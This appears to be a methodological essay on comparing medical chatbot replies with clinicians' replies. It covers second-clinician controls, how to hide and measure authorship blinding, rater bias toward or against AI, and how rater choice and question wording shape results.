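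OpenAI has since used human judges as well. For its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users got in May 2026, above the physicians on every criterion. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did. This design is closer to the method described here than a rubric score is, and the result suggests that lack of time is not the only reason clinicians are rated lower. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product and chose both the conversations and the criteria.

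Clinicians offered unlimited time may still spend little of it on each reply. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a study at Dartmouth College, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians what they would write to a patient if they had unlimited time. The researchers paid $50 for every ten replies and expected ten to take an hour, or six minutes each. The Hannover team spent at least five times as long on a reply, under the ordinary pressure of hospital work. A study that offers unlimited time should therefore report how long the clinicians spent.

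### One hospital, three sets of replies

The Dartmouth study also shows how much the content of a reply changes with the conditions. The researchers built three test sets from about 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians in one rural US health system. The first contains 300 patient messages and the replies that 196 clinicians sent. For the second, four experienced nurses wrote ideal replies to another 300 messages. For the third, a physician with more than 15 years of experience wrote ideal replies to 100 partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could publish without exposing any patient. A language model then labelled each sentence by its purpose.

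| Share of replies that contain | Sent in care (196 clinicians) | Ideal (four nurses) | Ideal (one physician) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| Questions about medication | 2% | 9% | 79% |
| What to do if things get worse | 3% | 7% | 56% |
| A treatment plan or instructions | 27% | 24% | 5% |

The messages and the authors differ between the sets, so extra time can't explain the whole difference. The nurses and the physician filled in a form with a separate box for each purpose, including one for a backup plan, and people tend to write something in an empty box. The replies sent in care also came from people under time pressure, who often pasted in standard paragraphs. It would still be a mistake to treat the three columns as measurements of a single "clinician".

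The choice of clinician reply could decide the result of a comparison. The smaller models in the study, when given only a basic instruction, asked about symptoms in about 2% of their drafts. Raters would hardly notice this weakness if they compared the drafts with replies sent in care, because the clinicians seldom asked either. If raters care about missing questions, a model could lose most of its reply points when compared with the physician's ideal replies. That might be unfair to the model, since patients at this hospital rarely get such questions in writing from anyone.

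### Clinicians who use AI

The clinician may also have had help from a model. The Decoder cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% the year before. Not all of them use it to write to patients, but researchers who collect replies from a hospital inbox this year can no longer assume that clinicians wrote them unaided. If some replies began as model drafts, the study partly compares a model with a model, which will tend to make the two sets of replies look alike.

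Giving clinicians AI help can also raise the standard. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed 107 cases with and without AMIE, a medical language model from Google. Blinded subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. A model that matches the unassisted cardiologists might therefore be rated below the assisted ones.

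Researchers often bar clinicians from using AI to write their replies. Dennstädt and colleagues let their three radiation oncologists consult the literature and the internet but no generative AI, and OpenAI set a similar rule for its physicians in 2026. The ban makes sense if the claim is about what clinicians know and can do without AI. If the claim is about current practice, the ban excludes a tool that most US doctors now use, so the study compares the model with the practice of a few years ago. In that case, researchers should accept replies written with or without AI and record which ones had AI help, where the hospital's software logs it.

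### Different is not wrong

Even a study that chooses its clinicians well has only one clinician's reply to each message, and another competent clinician might have replied differently.

Seegmiller and colleagues measured how much clinicians' replies to the same message differ. They asked a primary care physician and two nurses to answer the same 40 messages, then treated each person's reply as a draft and each of the others' replies as a target. A language model matched sentences in the draft to sentences in the target. Unmatched sentences in the draft count as text to delete, and unmatched sentences in the target count as text to add. If the draft has eight sentences, the target has six and two match, the draft's precision is 2/8, or 25%, and its recall is 2/6, or 33%. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 29%.

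Across all pairs of clinicians, the average F1 was 24%, meaning that a colleague's reply would have saved a clinician only about a quarter of the editing. The best large commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, reached 26% against one physician's replies to all 100 messages. By this measure, the model's replies were about as close to a clinician's as another clinician's were. The remaining 74% is therefore not a measure of the model's errors, since clinicians' replies differed from each other slightly more on average.

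One patient wrote that weakness was making everyday activities harder. One clinician asked where the weakness was, whether it came and went, and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure. Another asked about fever, weight loss, abdominal pain, and blood in bowel movements. Both wanted the patient to make an appointment, and both described symptoms that would need emergency care. The questions overlap very little, but it would be hard to call either set wrong based on that message alone.

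Clinicians sometimes differ on principle. On 53% of the 40 messages, at least one of the three clinicians told the patient what to do if things got worse and at least one didn't. Some clinicians told the researchers that such plans burden patients more than they help. A rater who shares that view will score a model's list of warning signs differently from a rater who includes such a list in every message.

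*First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a safety test built from specialists' written advice to primary care doctors at Stanford. It used reviewers from several institutions so that one institution's routines would not determine what counted as appropriate. Researchers who compare a model with one clinic's replies could also choose raters from several institutions.

Differences from the clinician's reply can still be harmful. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the drug. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A count of matching sentences would treat this difference the same as a change from one sensible question to another, and only a rater with clinical judgment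 can tell them apart.

### The second-clinician control

Raters who compare a model's reply with a clinician's will sometimes prefer the clinician's for reasons of taste, emphasis or local habit, just as they would sometimes prefer one clinician's reply to another's. A worse-than-clinician rate of 20% could therefore be alarming or ordinary, and the study needs a way to find out which.

The remedy is to have a second clinician reply to the same messages and to process those replies in the same way. Raters see each one beside the first clinician's reply, in random order, and answer the same question under the same rule for ties. The human benchmark for the model's rate is the share of reply points at which raters judge the second clinician's reply to be worse.

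If the two clinicians are interchangeable, the benchmark follows from the share of ties. Call that share t, and let p be the share of pairs in which raters judge the first clinician's reply worse. Because the clinicians are interchangeable, raters judge the second one's reply worse equally often. The three outcomes cover all pairs, so p + p + t = 1, and

p = (1 − t) / 2

| Share of ties | Each clinician judged worse |
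|---|---|
| 0% (raters must choose) | 50% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% |

If 40% of comparisons are ties, an ordinary clinician loses to a colleague 30% of the time. Expecting a good model to have a loss rate near zero therefore holds it to a standard that clinicians don't meet against each other. In the Ayers study, where raters could not declare a tie, the benchmark would have been 50%, and the model lost 21.4% of comparisons.

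The two clinicians can be "interchangeable" without being equally good. If researchers draw both from the same pool, have them work under the same conditions and decide at random whose reply counts as the first, neither position has an advantage, and the formula holds on average. The study then has to measure t.

The formula fails when the two clinicians reply under different conditions. Suppose the first reply came from the patient's own doctor and the second from a colleague who had never met her. The colleague might lose 40% of pairs, win 20% and tie 40%. The benchmark is then the measured loss rate of 40%, which reflects the replies patients get when their own doctor is away. That may be a fair standard for a chatbot, which hasn't met the patient either. But if the first clinician had three minutes and the second had an hour, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the extra time.

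In the cardiology study, the two human sources, assessments written with and without AMIE's help, were not interchangeable. Raters saw no difference in about 20.6% of cases, so if the two sources had been equivalent, each would have lost 39.7% of the comparisons. The unassisted assessments lost 46.7% and the assisted ones 32.7%. Each differs from 39.7% by 7 percentage points, which shows how much the raters valued AMIE's help.

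The share of ties can differ between model-clinician pairs and clinician-clinician pairs, which complicates the comparison. In an invented study of 200 messages, a model and a second clinician do equally well against the first clinician, but raters call fewer ties in the model's pairs because its replies are longer and organised differently.

| Compared with the first clinician | Better | Tie | Worse | Worse-than-clinician rate |
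|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clinician | 60 | 80 | 60 | 30% |
| Model | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% |

The model's loss rate is 15 points above the benchmark, although it wins as often as it loses. Researchers should report wins and ties beside the losses so that readers can see this. Still, 90 patients got a reply that raters liked less, compared with 60, and whether that difference matters depends on how bad the losing replies were.

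The same reasoning applies to serious faults. If raters find one reply seriously worse in 6% of pairs written by two clinicians, each clinician is seriously worse in 3% on average, and that is the rate to compare with the model's rate of serious losses. Matching this benchmark doesn't show that the model's rate is acceptable, because the clinicians themselves may make too many serious mistakes.

Few studies have collected the replies this control requires. Dennstädt and colleagues come close, since three specialists from different centres answered all 50 of their questions. Their reviewers scored the answers one at a time, but could have compared the specialists' answers in pairs. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* also has three experts, anaesthetists who each answered 34 questions. The researchers paired every model answer with each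 anaesthetist's answer and had GPT-5.2 choose the better one. GPT-5.2 was given the relevant guidelines and told to penalise contradictions with them, while the anaesthetists had written without access to guidelines. Pairing the anaesthetists' answers with one another would not have removed this disadvantage, since all three shared it, but it would have shown how often GPT-5.2 marks down one experienced anaesthetist's answer in favour of another's.

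Pairing the three experts' answers to each question gives three human pairs per question, or 102 across the 34 questions, and requires no new answers. The 102 pairs aren't independent observations, because each answer appears in two of them. The paper makes the same point about its model comparisons, in which each model answer is compared with three expert answers, and counts the question as the independent unit.

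The money or time needed for a second reply depends on the kind of medicine. At the fee Rutunda and colleagues paid their GPs, second replies to 200 questions would cost about $1,090. At the Hannover centre's pace, they would take specialists 100 to 400 hours. A study without the budget or time for that can collect second replies for only a random quarter of its reply points, but its benchmark will be less precise.

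## Hiding who wrote the reply

The second-clinician control assumes that raters treat the model's replies the same way as the clinicians'. They may not if they can tell which replies are the model's. Removing names is quick, but making the texts hard to tell apart takes more work, and some methods change the advice that raters are supposed to judge.

### What gives the model away

Length is the most obvious clue to who wrote a reply. ChatGPT's replies in the Ayers study were four times as long as the physicians', and Ruben and colleagues found many other differences in the same material. They asked eleven student assistants to code 65 pairs of replies, scoring each feature from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The assistants didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the replies.

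| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Personal, attentive tone | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Structured, step-by-step advice | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Most features of a reply other than jargon would help a rater guess who wrote it. Smaller clues include spelling mistakes and abbreviations, which physicians leave when they type between appointments and models rarely produce unless told to. Models often add headings, and some of their replies include a statement that an AI wrote them.

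Even so, people are often bad at spotting AI text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can tell AI content from human content. Of 24 results on text, only two were reliably better than chance. In one study, 45 licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from experts' answers to newspaper readers. In another, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course picked out AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Because results vary this much, researchers need to check the blinding in each new comparison.

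### Disguising the replies

The simplest precaution is to randomize the order of the two replies separately for each pair. This leaves the medical content unchanged, but it only prevents raters from identifying the model's reply by its position.

Researchers can also delete statements that identify the author. Robinson, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, compared four urologists with two GPT-4 chatbots on 20 questions about an enlarged prostate. They cut lines such as "Consult a healthcare provider to determine the best course of action." A patient might not miss that vague line, but a rule that removes every mention of a doctor would also remove advice to go to an emergency department if you can't pass urine. Raters might then mark the model down for the researchers' omission. The cuts can also raise the ratings of a model that keeps telling patients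 to ask a doctor when it should answer the question. It is safer to delete only the statements about being an AI and keep all advice on seeking care, even where it hints at the author.

Giving both replies the same format removes visual clues to who wrote them. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which compared AI products with one another, researchers built a display that made both answers look the same. They treated ratings of the versions with citations as secondary, because the choice and style of sources could still reveal the product. If replies to patients are all shown as plain text, raters can't credit the model for useful formatting, such as a heading "When to call an ambulance" that helps a frightened reader find the important part.

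Cutting replies to the same length hides a clue to who wrote them, but it also removes content. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of possible diagnoses from Google's AMIE with those of the clinicians who saw the same 98 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE usually listed more, so the researchers cut the longer list for each patient to match the shorter one. AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis for 88 patients, but its first three included it for only 73. If the clinicians had always listed three possibilities, the cut would have removed the final diagnosis from 15 of AMIE's lists. It would also have protected AMIE from criticism for suggesting too many unlikely conditions.

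Researchers can instead ask for replies of similar length before anyone writes. A clinician who normally writes 50 words may pad the reply, so it no longer shows what patients receive. A model limited to 50 words may leave out warning signs it would otherwise include. A limit on the model makes most sense if the finished product will have the same limit.

The most thorough way to hide who wrote a reply is to have a language model rewrite both replies in one style. Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to put both sides' treatment plans into a single template, then checked 270 outputs by hand. This check matters because rewriting can lose or distort facts. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rephrase hospital notes, then used Gemini 2.5 to check samples from two of them fact by fact.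 The original notes supported about 90% of the facts in Llama 3.1's versions, but those versions kept only 59% of the original facts. The models also made some obvious errors, such as mistaking a blood pressure for a breathing rate.

Those models had seven or eight billion parameters, and hospital notes are longer and messier than most replies to patients, so a current model would probably do much better. Still, one altered dose could change a rater's verdict, and the reply's original author would be blamed for the rewriter's error. A rewriter might also correct a dangerous dose without anyone noticing. A clinician who isn't a rater should therefore compare every rewritten reply with its original. If the budget allows, one group of raters can judge the originals and another the rewritten versions, to show whether rewriting changed the result.

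### Six diabetes specialists and GPT-5.1

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, tested a chatbot that explains readings from continuous glucose monitors, sensors that track blood sugar day and night. They took sensor data for 12 people, nine with type 1 diabetes and three with type 2, from public datasets and invented a patient history for each. Six senior UK diabetes specialists each took two cases and answered 12 questions per case, the way they would write to a patient. The questions included what to do about alcohol and whether a sudden spike was real or a sensor fault.

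GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. It received the case, summary statistics, graphs of the readings, and two passages per question retrieved from a library that included guidelines and patient leaflets. The same six specialists then rated the 288 replies between November 2025 and February 2026. Three specialists rated each reply, and none rated their own, which gave 864 ratings. They scored six qualities from 1 to 5, flagged safety concerns, and guessed whether a human or a language model had written the reply.

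| Measure | GPT-5.1 with retrieval | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.37 | 3.58 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |
| Actionability (clear, feasible next steps) | 4.42 | 3.43 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| Mean length | 211 words | 73 words |
| Minor safety concern | 40 of 432 ratings | 42 of 432 ratings |
| Major safety concern | 3 of 432 ratings | 3 of 432 ratings |

The gap in overall quality was 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87), but the blinding had largely failed. Raters named the source correctly in 697 of the 864 ratings (80.7%), got it wrong in 100 and weren't sure in 67. When they made a definite guess, they were right 87.5% of the time. Five of the six raters got 82% to 100% of their definite guesses right, and the sixth got exactly half right.

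Length probably helped raters recognise the chatbot. The researchers suggested 150 to 250 words to the specialists but didn't insist, and one specialist averaged only 40. They gave the chatbot no word limit. They also asked the chatbot for warm, flowing paragraphs in the manner of "a caring doctor sitting across from the patient", but asked the specialists for plain English in their usual style. That difference may have helped raters recognise the chatbot, and may also explain some of the gap in empathy. Each rater also read 72 of the chatbot's replies, which gave them plenty of practice in recognising its style.

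The chatbot's and the specialists' replies received equal numbers of safety flags. Explaining a flag was optional, and 20 of the 23 explanations concerned the chatbot. Thirteen of those 20 were about eligibility for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and reduce weight, under the National Health Service's body mass index rules. So many comments on one point suggest a weakness in the chatbot's knowledge of local policy. But raters who recognised the chatbot may have been more willing to write down what was wrong with it, and the specialists' short replies offered less to object to. The equal number of flags therefore doesn't show that the two sides made equally serious mistakes.

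### Why adjusting for length doesn't restore blinding

Guo and colleagues checked whether length explained the scores. They fitted a model that predicts each rating from the reply's source, its word count and an interaction between the two, so the effect of length can differ between chatbot and specialist replies. The model also allows for some raters being stricter than others and for the three ratings of one reply being similar.

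Every 100 extra words were associated with an overall quality score 0.072 points higher for the chatbot and 0.055 points lower for the specialists, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. At the chatbot's rate, the 138 extra words in its average reply would account for about 0.10 points of the 0.78-point gap, or 0.29 points at the top of the estimate's confidence interval. Longer specialist replies scored lower on empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 words.

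This is decent evidence that raters weren't simply rewarding length, but it is weaker than it looks because the chatbot's and specialists' replies overlapped so little in length. Most specialists wrote far less than the chatbot, and one specialist, who averaged 191 words, must have written many of the long human replies. The model had no term for the individual author, so it can't fully separate the effect of length from that specialist's other habits. Adjusting for length can also hide a real advantage if a reply is longer because it explains when to seek help, since the patient benefits from the extra words.

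Even a perfect adjustment would leave the blinding broken. The gap in scores has up to three parts:

observed gap = difference in quality + effect of length + effect of recognising the author

Adjusting for word count can remove the second part but not the third, because a rater who recognised the chatbot from its tone scored the reply knowing, or strongly suspecting, who had written it. When raters nearly always guess correctly, their beliefs about who wrote each reply almost match the true source, so no calculation on the same ratings can separate the effect of those beliefs from a difference in quality.

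### Measuring how well blinding worked

Researchers can at least measure how much raters knew by recording source guesses. The percentage correct is a poor summary, because it depends on how many raters say "not sure" and on how many replies come from each side. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three alternatives from clinical trials. The most useful here is the Bang index, calculated separately for the model's replies and the clinicians':

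blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "not sure"

An index of zero means that correct and wrong guesses balance, and 1 means that raters recognised every reply. Some researchers treat values within 0.2 of zero as successful blinding, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call such cut-offs ad hoc and warn against relying on them. For the diabetes study, which had equal numbers of ratings on each side, the average of the two indices is (697 − 100) ÷ 864 = 0.69.

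The same calculation works for other comparisons. The AMIE counts in the table are calculated from published percentages. CaBot is an AI system that discusses diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read discussions by CaBot and by human experts without knowing which were which. The row on sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, comes from a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by AI or by sonographers.

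| Comparison | Correct | Wrong | Not sure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes chatbot and specialists | 697 | 100 | 67 | 0.69 |
| AMIE and clinicians in Boston | 58 | 24 | 16 | 0.35 |
| AI and sonographers | 1,130 | 845 | 1,520 | 0.08 |
| CaBot and human experts | 16 | 45 | 1 | −0.47 |

When evaluators in the Boston study made a guess, they were right about 70% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues report that evaluators guessed correctly in "only 59%" of cases, but that is a share of all 98 cases, including those in which evaluators made no guess. The lower figure can mislead because it looks close to chance. The disguise probably helped, since the index is half that of the diabetes study, but evaluators could still often identify the source.

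CaBot's index was negative because the physicians guessed wrong nearly three times as often as they guessed right. If they had noticed no difference between the texts, about half their guesses should have been right, so they had noticed something and attached the wrong label to it. The negative index therefore isn't a sign of especially good blinding. One physician found "AI speech patterns" in a discussion written by a physician. The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher than the human experts', perhaps partly because they thought humans had written CaBot's.

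Researchers should report the index for each side as well as the average. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an acupuncture trial as an example. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, for an index of 1. Of the 21 who received a sham version, 19 also guessed that it was real, for an index of −0.81. The patients could hardly tell the treatments apart, since nearly all of them gave the same answer. Raters who think that every polished reply comes from a chatbot could produce the same pattern.

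Robinson's urology study shows the value of scoring chatbot and human replies separately. Its five lay volunteers recognised 54% of chatbot replies and 61% of urologists' replies, which gives indices of 0.08 and 0.22, slightly better than chance. Overall, 59% of their guesses were correct, and the paper compares this with 67% for random guessing. However, 67% is the score for answering "human" every time, because urologists wrote two-thirds of the replies.

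"Not sure" answers are hard to interpret. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* describes the concern that people may choose this answer to seem balanced, even when they have a suspicion. The alternative is to make everyone guess, as in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. Here, its index would be the share of the model's replies that raters attribute to the model minus the share of clinicians' replies that they attribute to the model. This figure is easy to understand, but it treats confident and random guesses alike. Asking raters for a guess and then for their confidence records both.

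Asking raters to guess who wrote each reply can also weaken the blinding, because raters who have to guess after every reply will start looking for clues. In one of the experiments Ramos reviewed, people who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for people who didn't know. The sample was only 21 women, but the risk is plausible. One remedy is to show each rater a sample of the replies again at the end and collect the guesses then.

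### When quality gives the answer away

Raters can correctly guess which reply the AI wrote without recognizing its style. If they expect AI replies to be better, and the AI replies are better, they will guess correctly just by judging quality.

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) shows how strongly guesses about who wrote a text can follow its quality. One hundred clinicians read case descriptions of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, all written by AI. They attributed 77.8% of the cases to AI when the models wrote from a basic instruction, but only 14.7% when the models used the researchers' full method, which also produced cases the clinicians rated higher. The clinicians seem to have expected AI writing to be poor, and so assumed that a person had written the better cases.

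Robinson's volunteers apparently shared that expectation. They gave replies they believed to be human an average of 2.7 for empathy, and those they attributed to a chatbot 2.1. The chatbots' replies actually averaged 3.0 and the urologists' 2.1. A model that writes better than clinicians would get a low or even negative index with such raters, but a high one with raters who expect AI to write better, even if nothing in its style revealed that it was a chatbot.

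To separate the two explanations, researchers can look only at pairs that raters scored as equal. If raters still identify the model in 80% of those pairs, they must be using something other than perceived quality, such as tone or format. If their accuracy falls to 50%, quality was probably the main clue. Raters who recognized the author by style and then adjusted their scores could bias this test, so it also helps to ask raters how they identified the author. An answer like "it had no spelling mistakes" points to style, while "it covered everything" points to quality.

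### What raters do with their suspicions

A recognised reply only matters for the result if recognition changes the verdict. Ruben and colleagues tested this with their true and false authorship labels. Each participant imagined being the patient and rated one reply under one label. These are the average scores for empathy, from 1 to 5:

| | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" | Effect of the label |
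|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 | +0.35 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 | +0.25 |

The "physician" label raised the scores of both kinds of reply, and ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern. The text of the reply affected scores much more than the label did, since ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher under either label.

The table also shows how a comparison would change if raters recognized who wrote every reply. In this group, ChatGPT leads by 1.02 points on average when both replies carry the same label. When both carry their true labels, its lead falls by 0.30 points to 0.72 (3.30 against 2.58).

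The raters were lay people, and diabetes specialists may feel differently about AI. The researchers excluded anyone who misremembered the stated author or who failed other checks, which left 978 people who had been told "physician" and only 476 who had been told "chatbot". If random assignment had made the groups roughly equal in size, these exclusions removed many more people from the chatbot groups, and those who remained may have had unusual views.

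### Which way the bias runs

The direction of the bias depends on what raters think of AI. Suppose fully blinded raters, who must choose a winner, compare a model's reply with a clinician's at 100 reply points. They find the model's reply clearly better at 55, narrowly better at 25, narrowly worse at 10 and clearly worse at 10, so the worse-than-clinician rate is 20%. Now suppose the raters recognise the model's reply at 80% of the points in each of these four groups and cannot tell which reply is which at the rest. Their opinion of AI is strong enough to reverse a narrow verdict but not a clear one.

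| Raters | Verdicts that change | Worse-than-clinician rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully blinded | None | 20% |
| Recognise the model and dislike AI | 20 narrow wins become losses | 40% |
| Recognise the model and favour AI | 8 narrow losses become wins | 12% |

Aversion to AI raises the rate and a preference for AI lowers it. In this example aversion has the larger effect, because the model has more narrow wins that could become losses than narrow losses that could become wins. If raters can declare ties, a mild aversion can also turn ties into losses. Wrong guesses have the opposite effect, since a rater who dislikes AI and mistakes the clinician for the chatbot will penalise the clinician.

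When the claim is that a model is safe, raters' bias towards the model is a greater worry than bias against it, because favourable bias makes the model look safer than it is. A low rate of unsafe replies is more convincing if the raters recognised the model and distrusted it.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much recognition could have distorted the diabetes scores. If believing that a chatbot wrote a reply changes its score by a fixed amount, the gap between chatbot and clinician scores changes by about that amount times the blinding index. If the specialists had applied the same 0.30-point penalty as Ruben's lay raters, the chatbot would have lost 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.21 points, and its lead in empathy under full blinding would have been about 1.27 instead of 1.06. Favouritism could explain the chatbot's whole lead in overall quality only if the specialists had added 0.78 ÷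 0.69 = 1.13 points to every reply they thought it wrote. That is nearly four times the lay raters' penalty, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

Nobody measured what those six specialists thought of AI, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Researchers could measure such bias with Ruben's design. Before the main comparison, they would give each rater a few extra replies, some labelled with the true author and some with a false one, and explain the deception afterwards. The difference between a rater's scores for replies labelled as a chatbot's and those labelled as a clinician's would estimate how much the supposed author affects that rater's scores.

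## Who judges, and what they are asked

Blinded raters can still disagree about the quality of a reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, including on how well each reply set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 170 of the replies a 4 out of 5 on that measure, and a second gave 163 of the same 170 a 2. The second explained in an interview that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both views are reasonable, but a study with only one of these raters would have presented that rater's view as a fact about the chatbots.

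### Choosing raters

Raters need to know the field well enough to notice what a reply leaves out. How closely their specialty has to match the question is less certain. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test that checks replies against written criteria. They found no sign that judging within one's own specialty made a difference. But they had to infer the physicians' specialties from the cases they had received, so they could easily have missed an effect.

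*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) reports a small study in which three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients' answers in 41 dialogues. Their agreement was 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.48 in cases where they gave definite verdicts within their area of confidence. Leaving out the indefinite verdicts probably explains some of the rise, but letting raters mark a case as outside their field may still help and takes little effort.

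Raters should have no stake in the result, so they should not be the model's developers or, preferably, the clinicians who wrote the replies. In Guo's diabetes study, the human replies each specialist rated were written by colleagues on the same panel.

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to lead sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Two therapists rated its skill at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.15 before the training. They didn't know which version they were rating, but they were co-authors of the paper. A clinician from outside the project also rated 20 sessions, and those ratings showed a similar gain, from 0.19 to 0.69. This makes it unlikely that the co-authors' interest in the result explains the whole gain, though one outside rater can't show how much outside raters would disagree with each other.

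Hiring two raters per reply is cheap but often produces a tie. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were one against one, and there was no way to tell which verdict was unusual. A third rater guarantees a majority on a yes-or-no question, but not on a question with more options.

Training helps raters interpret the scale in the same way, but it is less likely to change what they believe good care is, so they may still disagree. Jafari's psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences, but their agreement was still poor on all eight scores. Huang's therapists prepared with training videos from the institute that publishes their rating scale. Their agreement afterwards ranged from 0.72 on use of session time to 0.23 on guided discovery, which is how well the model helped patients reach their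 own conclusions.

Some disagreement comes from the cases, and researchers can reduce it before rating starts by checking that raters have the facts they need. This is easier than finding raters who think alike. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that missing information explains only a small part of all disagreement.

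### What patients can judge

Patients know better than anyone whether they understand a reply and whether it feels kind. They are less able to judge whether it is correct, because a reply that omits a dangerous drug interaction can read just as smoothly as one that mentions it.

*EmoMed* (2026) tested seven models instructed to respond to users' emotions. In blinded comparisons, 44 adults preferred the warmer replies and perceived no loss of accuracy or safety. Most of the models had lost little of either, but Gemini 2.5's measured accuracy had fallen. This is consistent with warmth hiding mistakes, though the participants may have seen few of the affected replies. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, a 2024 survey, found a similar mismatch. Members of the public were most satisfied with AI replies to cardiology questions, while clinicians rated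 replies about endocrinology highest for information quality and empathy.

Lay people catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of AI advice about symptoms, participants often recognised inaccurate advice but missed some of it, and inaccuracy clearly lowered their trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which people often trusted an AI's medical advice even when it was demonstrably wrong. Patients probably catch the errors that conflict with something they already know.

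Patients can rate clarity, kindness and whether they would know what to do next, while clinicians rate accuracy and harm. Scores for kindness should stay separate from scores for content. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, found that people's impressions of empathy in two summaries depended mainly on tone and wording, not on clinical content. Patients should also rate replies without knowing who wrote them. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 people, who were 0.30 points more satisfied with AI replies than with human ones on a five-point scale. But satisfaction was lower when the researchers disclosed AI as the author than when they disclosed a human.

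### Five ways to ask

The wording of the question determines what a rater's answer can be used for.

| Question | What the answer provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | A winner for every pair | Near-random choices count as wins and losses |
| Which reply is better, or is there no difference? | Wins and losses that raters actually perceived | Some raters call ties much more readily than others |
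| How good is each reply, from 1 to 5, on accuracy, clarity and so on? | Where a reply is strong or weak | One general impression can drive all the scores |
| How severe could the harm be, and how likely is it? | A measure of danger that doesn't depend on the other reply | Clinicians have to guess how often rare harms occur |
| Would you send this reply to the patient? | Whether the reply meets a working clinician's standard | A "no" doesn't reveal what is wrong |

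Allowing ties can change the result considerably. In Won's study, physicians preferred the new patient simulator in 46.3% of cases and the old one in 24.4%, and saw no real difference in 29.3%. If they had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, the new simulator's share would have risen to 61% and the old one's to 39%.

Asking raters whether they would send a reply can reveal differences that separate scores for accuracy and completeness don't show. In *The potential utility of CHATGPT4.0 as an AI assistant*, a 2025 study of an older model, raters scored answers about Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The answers on treatment options and on how often to have an endoscopy both averaged 3.67 for accuracy and 4.00 for completeness, but raters' comfort in sending them averaged 3.00 for treatment and 3.67 for endoscopy. The difference is small enough to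 reflect one or two raters' preferences, and the scores don't explain it. Researchers would learn more if they let raters answer "as it is", "after changes" or "no", and asked which changes they would make.

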